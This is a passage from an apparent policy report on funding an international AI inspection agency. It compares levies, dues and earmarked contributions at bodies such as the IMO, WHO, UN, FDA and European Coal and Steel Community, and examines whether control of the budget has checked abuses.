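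Curl offers the International Maritime Organization's dues, which are based on shipping tonnage, as a model for an AI body. Dues set this way can fall on countries other than those where an industry's owners are based. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay more than a third of the dues because foreign shipowners register their vessels there. The three countries can recover the cost from registration fees, so much of the money comes from the shipowners. The United States has a small merchant fleet and pays only a few per cent.

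Moving a data centre costs far more than moving a ship's registration, but American companies already build data centres in other countries. If a Gulf state hosted an American company's chips, it would owe the dues on them under a system based on location, while the United States would owe them under one based on ownership. A host government could pass on its dues by taxing the data centres, much as shipping registries pass on theirs through fees. The companies would then pay much as they would under a levy, but the government could still keep the money instead of giving it to the agency.

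### Who could switch a levy off?

Like Curl's audit fees, a levy would need national laws behind it, because an international agency cannot fine a company or seize its property. The United States could therefore end most of the revenue from a worldwide levy on installed chips by repealing one law. Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage, but Congress could also repeal the levy by a simple majority.

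Which government has this power depends on where the levy is collected. Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a charge on chips as they leave the factory would give Taiwan the power. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and China would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. A tax on tokens, collected where customers live, would spread the power across many countries. Even if the United States refused to take part, a coalition whose residents bought $50 billion of AI services a year could fund the agency with a 1% tax.

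The United States could still retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed the local revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. In June 2025 Canada dropped a similar tax a day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, and note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. They may be right about the EU, though those laws regulate American companies without sending their money to an international body.

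The European Coal and Steel Community came closest to a levy that no single government could stop. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set it up by treaty in 1951 to run a common market in coal and steel. Its executive, the High Authority, charged producers a percentage of the average value of their output. It could set a rate of up to 1% on its own, but needed the approval of two-thirds of the member governments to go higher. It could add a surcharge of up to 5% for each quarter a payment was late, and national authorities had to enforce its decisions.

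The European Coal and Steel Community's levy started at 0.3% in January 1953, rose to 0.9% by July, and fell to 0.35% by 1957. It paid for administration, research and help for workers who lost their jobs. It also made the High Authority creditworthy, and in 1954 the US government lent it $100 million. The Community cut the rate to zero in 1998, and its treaty expired in 2002.

Having its own money did not let the High Authority overrule governments. When unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, it needed their permission to declare a crisis and limit production. They refused in May 1959, with France and West Germany among the opponents. An AI agency with a secure levy could be blocked in the same way if its members could veto its decisions, as the Executive Council could in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

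The Community's levy also depended on an unusual bargain. The six governments wanted to bind West Germany's heavy industry to its neighbours', and all gave up the same powers. Neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to let an outside body tax its AI companies and require its courts to enforce payment.

### The air-ticket levy behind Unitaid

France used a looser arrangement in 2006, when it began to tax air passengers to help fund Unitaid, an agency that pays for medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. The tax ranged from €1 for an economy ticket within Europe to €40 for business class on a long flight. Airlines collected it, and passengers hardly noticed. Fewer than a dozen countries in all introduced ticket levies, including Chile, South Korea and several African countries. France has provided more than half of Unitaid's money.

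French governments kept control of the tax and decided how to spend it. For several years before 2025, the law capped the amount for development at €210 million a year and sent the excess to domestic transport projects. In March 2025 France raised the charge on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40 to reduce its own budget deficit, and none of the increase was meant for Unitaid.

The ticket levy still did well to provide a health agency with income for two decades, and it needed no worldwide agreement. A few willing governments could start funding an AI agency in the same way, by each passing a small tax. But the ticket levy worked without the United States, the largest aviation market, because travellers leaving Paris pay the French tax whether or not the United States takes part. A levy on chips or training runs would raise little without the country that hosts most of them.

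### The carbon charge on ships

Governments nearly created a worldwide charge on shipping in 2025. Under the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework, large ships would have to meet two clean-fuel standards that became stricter every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fixed fee on the shortfall into a fund run by the organisation, and a ship that also missed the lower standard would pay more (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher transport costs. The fees would be $100 or $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide and might raise $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal editorial quoted in Townhall (2025).

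In April 2025, 63 countries approved the draft. The United States had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters. In August, four US cabinet members called the plan "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). American officials spent several months threatening other countries with tariffs, port charges and visa restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Is Strong-Arming the World to Keep It Using Fossil Fuels* (2025). In October, members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

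The talks resumed in London in late November 2026 and ended on 4 December without a decision. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session approved a weaker text. Members will choose next year between the fee and an alternative, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). No charge can now begin before 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The United States has instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas, a major American export, as a clean fuel.

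The American government had little financial hold over the organisation because it pays only a small share of the dues, and each of the 176 members has one vote. It put pressure on the other members instead. An AI agency with a fully secure income would be just as exposed to this kind of pressure if its decisions needed the votes of governments that trade with the United States.

The shipping charge's cost to Americans was also small, at about $15 a person each year by 2030, by Zaritsky and Patrick's estimate. They think the United States objects more to taxes that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends than to taxing shipping. Trump has declared that "while I am president, there will be no global taxes". A $500 million AI levy would be about a twentieth the size of the shipping charge, or $1.50 per American if Americans paid all of it, but its smaller size would not answer this objection.

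Congress could meet the objection by taxing American AI companies itself and passing the proceeds to the agency. This is the form of levy Washington is most likely to tolerate, but it would give the agency the least independence, because the agency would depend on Congress to keep passing on the money.

### What American law forbids

The American objection predates Trump. In January 1996, when members owed the UN almost $2.3 billion, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested charges on currency trading, fossil fuels or international travel. He told the BBC that such income would mean the UN was not "under the daily financial will of the Member States". According to *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (Browne 2002), a briefing for Congress, the State Department rejected any worldwide tax within days, and senators introduced a bill to stop all American payments if the UN tried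 to tax Americans.

That year Congress passed a narrower rule that barred voluntary contributions to the UN if the organisation taxed any American, and required the president to certify in advance that the UN was not trying to do so. Congress renewed the rule every year until at least 2002. The Helms-Biden law made a ban on UN taxes one of its first conditions, and also ruled out any official UN campaign for such a tax.

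In 1999 a report for the UN Development Programme proposed "a small tax on the amount of data sent through Internet" to pay for internet access in poorer countries. Congress responded with a restriction that it made permanent in 2001. The restriction is still in the U.S. Code, under *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses*, and bars the UN from using American money to create or enforce a treaty, resolution or regulation that lets the UN or its agencies tax "any aspect of the Internet or international currency transactions".

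That wording could well cover a tax on AI services that people buy online, but it is less likely to cover a charge on chips at the factory. It applies only to the UN and its related agencies, so a separate AI agency with its own treaty might fall outside it. It restricts how the UN spends American money, so Congress could still levy its own tax and give the proceeds to whomever it likes. A 2017 bill would have cut off all American payments, including dues, if the UN tried to impose a tax, but it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Prohibition of United Nations Taxation Act* (2017).

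The UN Charter is another barrier. Congress's audit office concluded in 1996 that the UN could not tax anyone inside a member state without at least amending the Charter. The United States said it would veto such an amendment. Governments can avoid this problem with a separate treaty, as they did for the oil pollution funds. The levy for those funds applies above 150,000 tonnes of oil a year. The United States never joined the current fund and pays for its oil spills through a national tax on oil.

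### Income that grows with compute

A levy at a fixed rate would give the agency a stake in the industry's growth. Tom's Hardware put investment by the same four companies at about $410 billion in 2025. A levy of 0.07% would have raised roughly $280 million that year and $500 million in 2026, an increase of about 80% without a vote by the members.

Revenue from a levy would fall if the agency enforced a limit on AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations in total, so a levy on runs of that size would raise nothing. If the halt also cut chip sales by 80%, a levy on new chips would bring in $100 million instead of $500 million, just when inspectors needed constant access to data centres. Revenue from a charge on installed chips would fall less, because the treaty would let companies keep running existing models and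 the chips would stay on the register until they wore out.

Officials might not let the loss of levy income affect their judgment. In October 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers, imposed quotas on steel output that lasted until 1988, even though a levy on that output provided some of its income. But member governments had agreed to the quotas, and many steel companies wanted protection from falling prices. An AI agency that imposed a cap would probably face opposition from companies and governments, and its staff would know that a strict cap could lead to some of them losing their jobs.

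Members could remove most of this incentive by fixing the budget first and working out the rate from it each year. The rate would be *B*/*Q*, where *B* is the approved budget and *Q* is the value of whatever the levy falls on. With a $500 million budget, a fall in investment from $740 billion to $148 billion would raise the rate from 0.07% to 0.34%. If the rate were capped at 1%, like the Coal and Steel Community's, the agency would keep its full income unless investment fell below $50 billion. Growth in investment would lower the rate without raising the agency's income. But members would have to agree on *B*, and if they decided by consensus, one government could again hold up the whole budget.

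## Does the source of the money change what an agency does?

An agency's funders can influence what it works on by paying for some tasks and not others. They can influence what it finds if inspectors who depend on a funder take fewer samples or read doubtful results in that funder's favour. They can also influence what it publishes if officials tone down, delay or leave out damaging findings.

Researchers know most about how funding affects an agency's choice of work, because budgets are public. Detecting a biased finding requires repeating the measurement independently, which few researchers have done. Suppressed findings mostly become known through leaks and official investigations.

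### How donors came to choose the UN's work

*How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) reports that in 2021 donors earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion and nearly 80% of the money for its development work. The UN's early aid programmes also relied on voluntary money, but their rules prohibited earmarks. Donors decided how much to give, and a governing body in which all members had a say decided how to spend it.

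In the 1960s the Netherlands and Sweden offered the UN extra money for particular purposes, and the UN began to change its rules to accept it. The UN Development Programme lifted its ban on earmarks in 1967. Neither government meant to take control away from the other members. But some forty years later donors were using the same rules to give earmarked money in place of their untied gifts, rather than in addition to them.

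As at the IAEA, poorer members have no say over such gifts. Graham called the result an "increasingly bilateral" UN in an earlier article, *Money and multilateralism*. Her historical evidence explains how the power to allocate money moved from members to donors, but does not measure how much the UN's work would have differed under the old rules. The change has been hard to reverse. In 2018 members adopted a Funding Compact, which asked donors for more untied money in exchange for better efficiency and openness, but by 2024 the untied share of voluntary funding had fallen.

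Donors' politics affect which agencies get the money. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of earmarked funding from 37 rich donor countries between 1990 and 2020. Far-right governments gave international organisations about 30% less than other governments. They preferred the International Organization for Migration, which manages migration, to the UN's refugee agency. When they funded the refugee agency, they were much more likely to pay for returning migrants to their home countries.

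These governments gave less partly because agencies refused some of what they wanted. Most UN organisations have human rights mandates, so they cannot run a project for one religion only or make aid depend on a country taking back its migrants. Governments that wanted such projects paid for them through their own aid programmes. A written mandate therefore gives an agency some protection, although The Global Observatory expects agencies to try harder to please their remaining donors as funding shrinks.

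Some of an agency's staff may welcome earmarks. In a 2026 survey experiment summarised in PoliSciData's *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work*, Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya showed staff at six UN organisations randomly chosen funding arrangements. Staff preferred earmarks that supported their own area of work. The type of earmark did not change how much money they thought their organisation should have, or what they expected it to charge for overheads. The funding was hypothetical, but the results suggest that a donor who wants to fund one unit will have the support of staff who work there.

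### What earmarking costs

Donors earmark partly to make sure that agencies spend their money well. The best test of whether this works is *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023), which compares earmarked projects with projects paid for from core funds. It covers 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Each organisation's evaluators had rated how well it designed and supervised its projects, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6. They allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years.

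| Organisation | Projects | Rating of earmarked projects compared with others | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | 0.07 lower | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | 0.03 lower | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | 0.20 higher | No |
| African Development Bank | 179 | 0.39 lower | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | 0.18 lower | No |

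Across all five, earmarked projects scored only 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale. But at the World Bank, earmarking raised yearly supervision costs by about 53% (an increase of 0.426 in the natural logarithm of costs). Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to the extra staff time that earmarks take up.

Donors might also pick weaker projects for political reasons, which would make earmarking look worse than it is. To correct for this, the researchers used the share of earmarked projects among World Bank loans of the same type in the same year. That share affects the chance that a project is earmarked but should not otherwise affect its quality, once they control for how well each loan type performs. This method gave a drop of 0.47 points, seven times the simple estimate. But it also gave a coefficient of 3.06 for supervision costs, which would mean that earmarked projects cost about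 21 times as much to supervise. That is hard to believe, so the simple estimates are probably a better guide.

The drop in performance also disappeared when the researchers measured whether projects had met their goals, and when donors financed a project alongside the Bank instead of through a trust fund. The study is therefore good evidence that earmarks create work, but weaker evidence that they harm results. It does not test for favouritism. *Pathologies in the United Nations Development System* (Baumann and Reinsberg, 2025) links earmarking to wider problems, such as duplicated work and poor coordination, which ratings of single projects would miss.

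### Staff who depend on donors

An official with a permanent contract can displease a donor at less risk than one whose job depends on that donor's money. In *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, Ege and Bauer (2017) used financial and staffing records from 15 UN agencies. They found that more voluntary money led to more staff, but the more an agency depended on voluntary money, the smaller its share of permanent staff in later years. They did not measure how officials behaved, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that this dependence makes an agency less independent.

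Donors also send their own auditors and investigators. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2025) reported a surge in requests for these reviews. Donors pay the people they send but do not always cover the agency's costs. The unit also recorded concerns that some donor conditions may unduly influence UN organisations and their independence.

Governments can use staff as well as money to gain influence. Governments with more of their nationals in an agency tend to attach looser earmarks to their funding, which suggests that they treat staff and earmarks as alternatives. *Siloes of influence* (Reinsberg and Heinzel, 2026), the introduction to a collection of new studies, warns that earmarks and programmes through which governments place their own people are splitting agencies into separate areas of national influence. UNSCOM, the first inspection body for Iraq, had an extreme version of this problem,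 since governments employed most of its experts.

### Who sets the World Health Organization's priorities?

The WHO has relied on donors for longer than most agencies of its size. Around nine-tenths of its income is voluntary, and donors earmark almost all of that, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* (2025). Curl's figure of over 75% is lower, probably because the two figures cover different years and count emergency appeals differently.

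The Gates Foundation, a private charity, was the WHO's second-largest funder between 2010 and 2023, providing 9.5% of its revenue. BMJ Group describes a study of all 640 grants the foundation made to the WHO from 2000 to 2024, which found that almost 60% of the $5.5 billion went to polio. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, and 0.2% went to water and sanitation.

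These figures show the foundation's priorities more clearly than its effect on the WHO. Without the grants, the WHO might have spent more of its own money on polio and less on cancer. But a gift that large takes up managers' time and determines which departments grow. The researchers put much of the blame on member states, which for four decades did not raise their dues in line with the WHO's needs.

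Some of the newer money is hard to trace. The WHO Foundation, a separate charity set up in 2020 to find more donors, publishes lists of the gifts it receives. According to an analysis summarised in ACORDS's *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, anonymous gifts of over $100,000 made up 48% of the foundation's receipts in its first three years. The donors it named included companies. Outsiders cannot check for a conflict of interest if they do not know who gave the money.

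### The delay in declaring Covid an emergency

The evidence on the WHO's priorities is about what it works on. Curl also reports a complaint about Covid, that fear of losing Chinese money limited what the WHO dared to publish.

Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, declared one on 30 January. An independent panel requested by member states concluded in 2021 that he could have done so on 22 January, so the disputed delay is eight days.

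Funding is a poor explanation for this delay. China contributed about $86 million for 2018 and 2019, most of it in dues, while the United States contributed about $893 million. The United States was not pressing for a tougher line at the time, and on 24 January President Trump publicly thanked China for its openness. However, WHO officials may have hoped for larger Chinese gifts later.

But WHO officials also had a more urgent reason to avoid a quarrel with China, because only China could give them data and let their experts in. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, officials complained privately in January 2020 that China was not sharing enough, while the organisation was praising it in public. The recordings are good evidence that officials held back their criticism, and they suggest that the motive was access more than money.

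The WHO had also been slow to act when the affected countries paid it almost nothing. In 2014 it waited until August to declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an emergency. Internal documents, also obtained by the Associated Press, showed that officials had worried in June about angering those countries and harming their economies.

A large Chinese pledge in May 2025 did not prevent criticism either. A month later, a WHO advisory group on the origins of Covid reported that China had not provided data the group had asked for, and that it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

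### Higher dues and the American exit

For years the WHO's members kept their dues flat. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, a 2018 review of reform proposals, listed ending this policy among those that members, particularly rich donors, had not accepted. After the pandemic, in May 2022, members agreed to raise dues in steps from less than a fifth of the WHO's core budget towards half by 2030–31.

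Dues came to about $957 million for 2022 and 2023. Members then approved two increases of 20%, which would take the total to about $1.38 billion for 2026 and 2027. That is a third of the current two-year budget of $4.2 billion. But that total includes an American share of 22%, and without it dues would cover only about a quarter of the budget.

In January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country left about $260 million in dues unpaid. The WHO lost more in voluntary contributions, which made up more than four-fifths of the $1.28 billion the United States gave in 2022 and 2023.

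The WHO cut its planned budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion, and its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026) for Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. It lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff to layoffs and voluntary departures. It also halved its senior leadership team, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations. By September 2026, Tedros was saying the WHO was not in crisis and would not need another round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

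China has become the largest payer of dues to the WHO, but its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China pledged $500 million over five years, but 林 reported that there was still no record of any payment 17 months later. Even if China pays in full, it will give $100 million a year, about a sixth of what the United States used to give. China has also put forward Song Li to be the next director-general, and that post could give it more influence than the money.

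The American exit greatly reduced how much work the WHO could do, but nobody has yet shown that it changed the WHO's findings. Raising dues earlier would have lessened the damage, but the WHO would still have lost the American share, because a member that leaves stops owing new dues.

### A changed ranking at the World Bank

The World Bank offers a better-documented case of pressure on a published result. Its *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank's leaders were asking members for more capital and expected China to play an important part in the deal. Bank staff had calculated that China would fall to 85th place that year. After senior managers pressured them, the staff changed some of the data, and the published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before.

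WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported this in September 2021, and the Bank stopped publishing the rankings. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the firm's account of her part in it. The case has no comparison group, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen. It does show that experienced officials changed a result while they needed money from China, though no one produced evidence that China had threatened to withhold its capital.

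### Auditors in Gujarat

To find out whether the payer affects an inspector's findings, researchers need to check them against someone else's readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which studied Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Factories could choose a lenient auditor, and some auditors sold reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

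The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.
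3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, they subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed on average, and a positive score meant that the auditor reported more pollution than the engineers found.

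Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

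This is the strongest evidence that a payer's control over an inspector changes what the inspector finds. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, but the rate was similar in both groups.

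The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test a levy on the plants. A compulsory levy might affect auditors in much the same way, provided that no plant could choose its auditor or withhold payment after a bad report.

### Company fees at the US drug regulator

An AI agency would differ from Gujarat's auditors because developers could not replace it with a cheaper competitor. A closer comparison is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees, which now exceed $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. These fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on medicines. A company owes the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug.

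In exchange, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. It negotiates these with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees.

The main benefit of the fees has been faster approval. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, because the FDA could hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost, even if the fees were blamed for every drug that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the fees made no significant difference to the rate of safety withdrawals.

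Other studies are less favourable. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA now approved many drugs just before its deadlines. They also reported that companies were more likely to withdraw these drugs later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and did not find the same pattern in their own records. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects.

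None of these studies is an experiment, and patients' groups had been demanding faster approvals before companies paid anything. The deadlines alone could have caused the harm that Carpenter and Olson describe, so a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes. There is little sign that the FDA favours a company because it has paid, which makes sense because all applicants pay and none can sell a drug without approval.

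The drug industry's fees most clearly affected which work the FDA did. Until 2002, the law did not let the agency spend them on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. The industry was paying for quicker approvals, so the number of reviewers grew, while the staff who looked for side effects had to rely on money from Congress. An AI agency that depended on fees for testing new models could run short of money to monitor models already in use.

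### From aid and health to AI inspections

Donors' paperwork would probably burden an AI inspectorate at least as much as it does a development bank, because few people can examine an advanced model and they would be spending time on reports to donors. The findings about priorities apply less directly. An aid agency can take on almost any project within a broad mandate, whereas a treaty could list the sites that inspectors must visit and how often. Donors would then have the most influence over work outside the list, such as developing new tests, much as they do at the IAEA.

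The Gujarat method depends on a measurement that someone else can repeat. Some AI inspections would be easier to repeat than pollution tests, because a second team could run the same test on a stored copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change daily. But inspectors would also have to judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate or its explanation credible. Two honest teams could disagree about that, so paying them for agreement might only teach them to copy each other. The conflict of interest would return in full if the agency licensed private auditors and let developers choose among them.

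The comparison with drug fees applies best to an agency that can keep an AI model off the market. If the agency could only inspect and report, a developer would lose little by paying late.

The evidence is weakest on whether funding affects what an agency publishes, and this is also where an AI agency would be most vulnerable to pressure. In 2020, China supplied a small part of the WHO's money but controlled access to Wuhan. If an AI agency were funded according to the UN scale of assessments, the United States and China could threaten to withhold both money and access, and researchers would find it hard to tell which threat had softened a report.

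The nearest precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors watched the United States, its largest funder, destroy its chemical weapons until 2023. The organisation openly recorded that the country had missed its final deadline, in 2012. But the US government had announced years earlier that it would be late, so the inspectors never had to reveal something their largest funder wanted to hide.

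## Has control of the budget ever stopped an abuse?

Funders who can influence an agency's work might also be able to stop it from abusing its powers. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) lists control by funders among seven ways of holding powerful organisations to account. The others are discipline by superiors, supervision by member states, court cases, pressure from investors and customers, criticism from similar organisations, and damage to reputation. A funder can demand reports and cut the budget if it objects to what it reads. The English Parliament built up its power this way in the seventeenth century, and Grant and Keohane give the withholding of UN dues as a modern example.

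They consider control of the budget a strong check on international organisations, because most depend on governments for money. They use "abuse" to cover both the use of power without authority and decisions that those entitled to judge consider unwise or unjust. An AI inspector who passed a developer's model to a rival would be exceeding his authority. An inspector who shut down a data centre on weak evidence might have the authority to do so but use it badly.

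### Four conditions

Grant and Keohane argue that accountability needs information, sanctions, and agreement about what the rules are and who may enforce them. This implies four conditions for holding an agency accountable through its budget.

1. The payers must learn of the abuse.
2. They must act for the whole membership. A government that stops paying because it dislikes a report is bargaining for itself.
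3. They must be able to cut the abuse without cutting the mandate. Otherwise the threat would hurt work they want, and the agency's leaders may not believe it.
4. The agency must have no other income. If it earns a share *f* of its budget *B* for itself, its payers can take away at most (1 − *f*) × *B*.

Members disagree about what officials owe them, so it is often hard to tell whether payers are acting for the whole membership. Grant and Keohane distinguish between agents, who should do what the people who appointed them want, and trustees, who should carry out the duties of their office even if those people object. Judges are trustees, so a government that cuts their pay over a ruling is not correcting an abuse. Inspectors who report on the governments that pay them are in much the same position. But members can reasonably expect the inspectors' agency to obey them on travel costs or hiring.

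### The European Commission's resignation in 1999

The European Commission manages the European Union's programmes. National governments supply most of the money, but the European Parliament votes each year on whether to approve the Commission's accounts. The EU's auditors refused to vouch for the 1996 spending, and in March 1998 Parliament postponed its vote, according to the European University Institute's history *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)*. Allegations of fraud and favouritism multiplied in the following months. Paul van Buitenen, a financial controller at the Commission, gave internal documents to the Green party, and the Commission suspended him, as Bickel reported in the German weekly *Jungle World*.

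On 17 December 1998 the European Parliament voted 270 to 225 against approving the European Commission's 1996 accounts. One complaint was that the Commission had not provided enough evidence about fraud in its humanitarian aid office, according to The Irish Times' *Commission faces censure motion on budget of '96*.

The vote did not take money from the Commission, which had spent the 1996 budget long before, or remove anyone from office. Parliament had a separate power to dismiss all the Commissioners together, which required two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its 626 members. A motion to do so failed on 14 January 1999, with 232 votes in favour and 293 against, according to Gerbet's *The crisis of the Santer Commission*. It was 82 votes short of a majority of members. Parliament then asked five outside experts to investigate.

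The Committee of Independent Experts' *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* (1999), issued on 15 March, found no proof that any Commissioner had gained financially, but it concluded that Commissioners had lost control of their officials. The committee complained that it was hard to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". According to EUI's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)*, members of Parliament and journalists seized on that sentence at once. Parliament seemed certain to dismiss the Commission, and all the Commissioners resigned that night. The decision to set up a stronger anti-fraud office followed in June.

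The vote on the accounts started this process, but the Commission left office because the parliament could also threaten to dismiss it. With power over the accounts alone, the parliament could have embarrassed the Commission but not removed it.

The Council, which represents the governments that supplied most of the money, was less demanding than Parliament. It recommended approving the 1996 accounts. On the day the experts reported, it recommended approving the 1997 accounts too, as Parliament complained in a resolution held by CVCE, an archive of European history. The experts found that Parliament had properly considered the auditors' reports and the Council had not. Governments evidently do not always monitor the organisations they fund.

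The parties in Parliament had their own interests in the dispute. Most of the Commissioners under attack were Socialists, and the Socialist group's leaders tried to protect them. Germany's Christian Democrats, who had no Commissioner, were among the harshest critics. The outside inquiry helped because its members had taken no part in this party dispute.

Tight budgets had contributed to the problem. The Commission had taken on large programmes without enough staff and relied on outside contractors it had little control over. Most Commissioners blamed the staff shortage. The experts gave this excuse little weight, because the Commission itself had chosen austere budgets since 1995. But an AI agency whose members refused to let its budget grow could end up in the same position, with too few employees to supervise its contractors.

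### An inspector general for the UN

Congress had more direct success at the UN in 1994. Its audit office, the GAO, had found in 1992 that the UN's auditors gave members too little oversight of the UN's finances. In March 1993 Richard Thornburgh, the UN's departing head of administration, recommended an inspector general. That June the House of Representatives passed a bill to withhold 10% of American dues in the 1994 financial year, and 20% the year after, until the UN had an inspector general. *U.N. Regular Budget Funding* (Bite, 1995) says the bill later became law. The United States then paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, so withholding 20% of its dues would hold back about 5% of that budget.

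In November 1993 the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, formally proposed the new office. The General Assembly created it on 29 July 1994 as the Office of Internal Oversight Services, and in September the State Department certified that it met the law's conditions.

This case meets most of the conditions for budget control to work. Auditors had identified the weakness, every member stood to gain from better oversight, and the Assembly could satisfy Congress with one resolution. The UN also had little other income. But a senior UN official had already asked for the same reform, so Congress may only have sped up the reform. Congress got an office that could look for abuses but still had to find them.

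Some members of Congress soon complained that it was slow and short of staff. Others replied that American arrears made it hard to hire more people. Bite found no sign that the US government had ever evaluated whether its withholdings achieved their goals.

In 2006 GAO reported that the new office's funding arrangements limited its ability to investigate areas at high risk of fraud. The office relied partly on payments from the programmes it audited, and their managers could refuse to pay. Managers of the oil-for-food programme, which also paid for weapons inspections in Iraq, turned down some of its requests for money. An independent inquiry later found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies trading under the programme. In 2011 GAO found that the office had become more independent, but that some of its funding arrangements still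 limited its independence.

### A patent agency that lives on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs a system that lets inventors seek patents in many countries with one application. In 2012 news emerged that it had sent American-made computers to North Korea and Iran as technical assistance. The Japan Times (2015) reported that employees said the agency had stifled their concerns for years.

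Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, asked the US government to freeze its contributions to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) until the agency gave investigators full access to documents and witnesses. She recalled in a hearing, published as *Establishing Accountability at the World Intellectual Property Organization* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2016), that WIPO's director-general, Francis Gurry, refused to let his employees testify.

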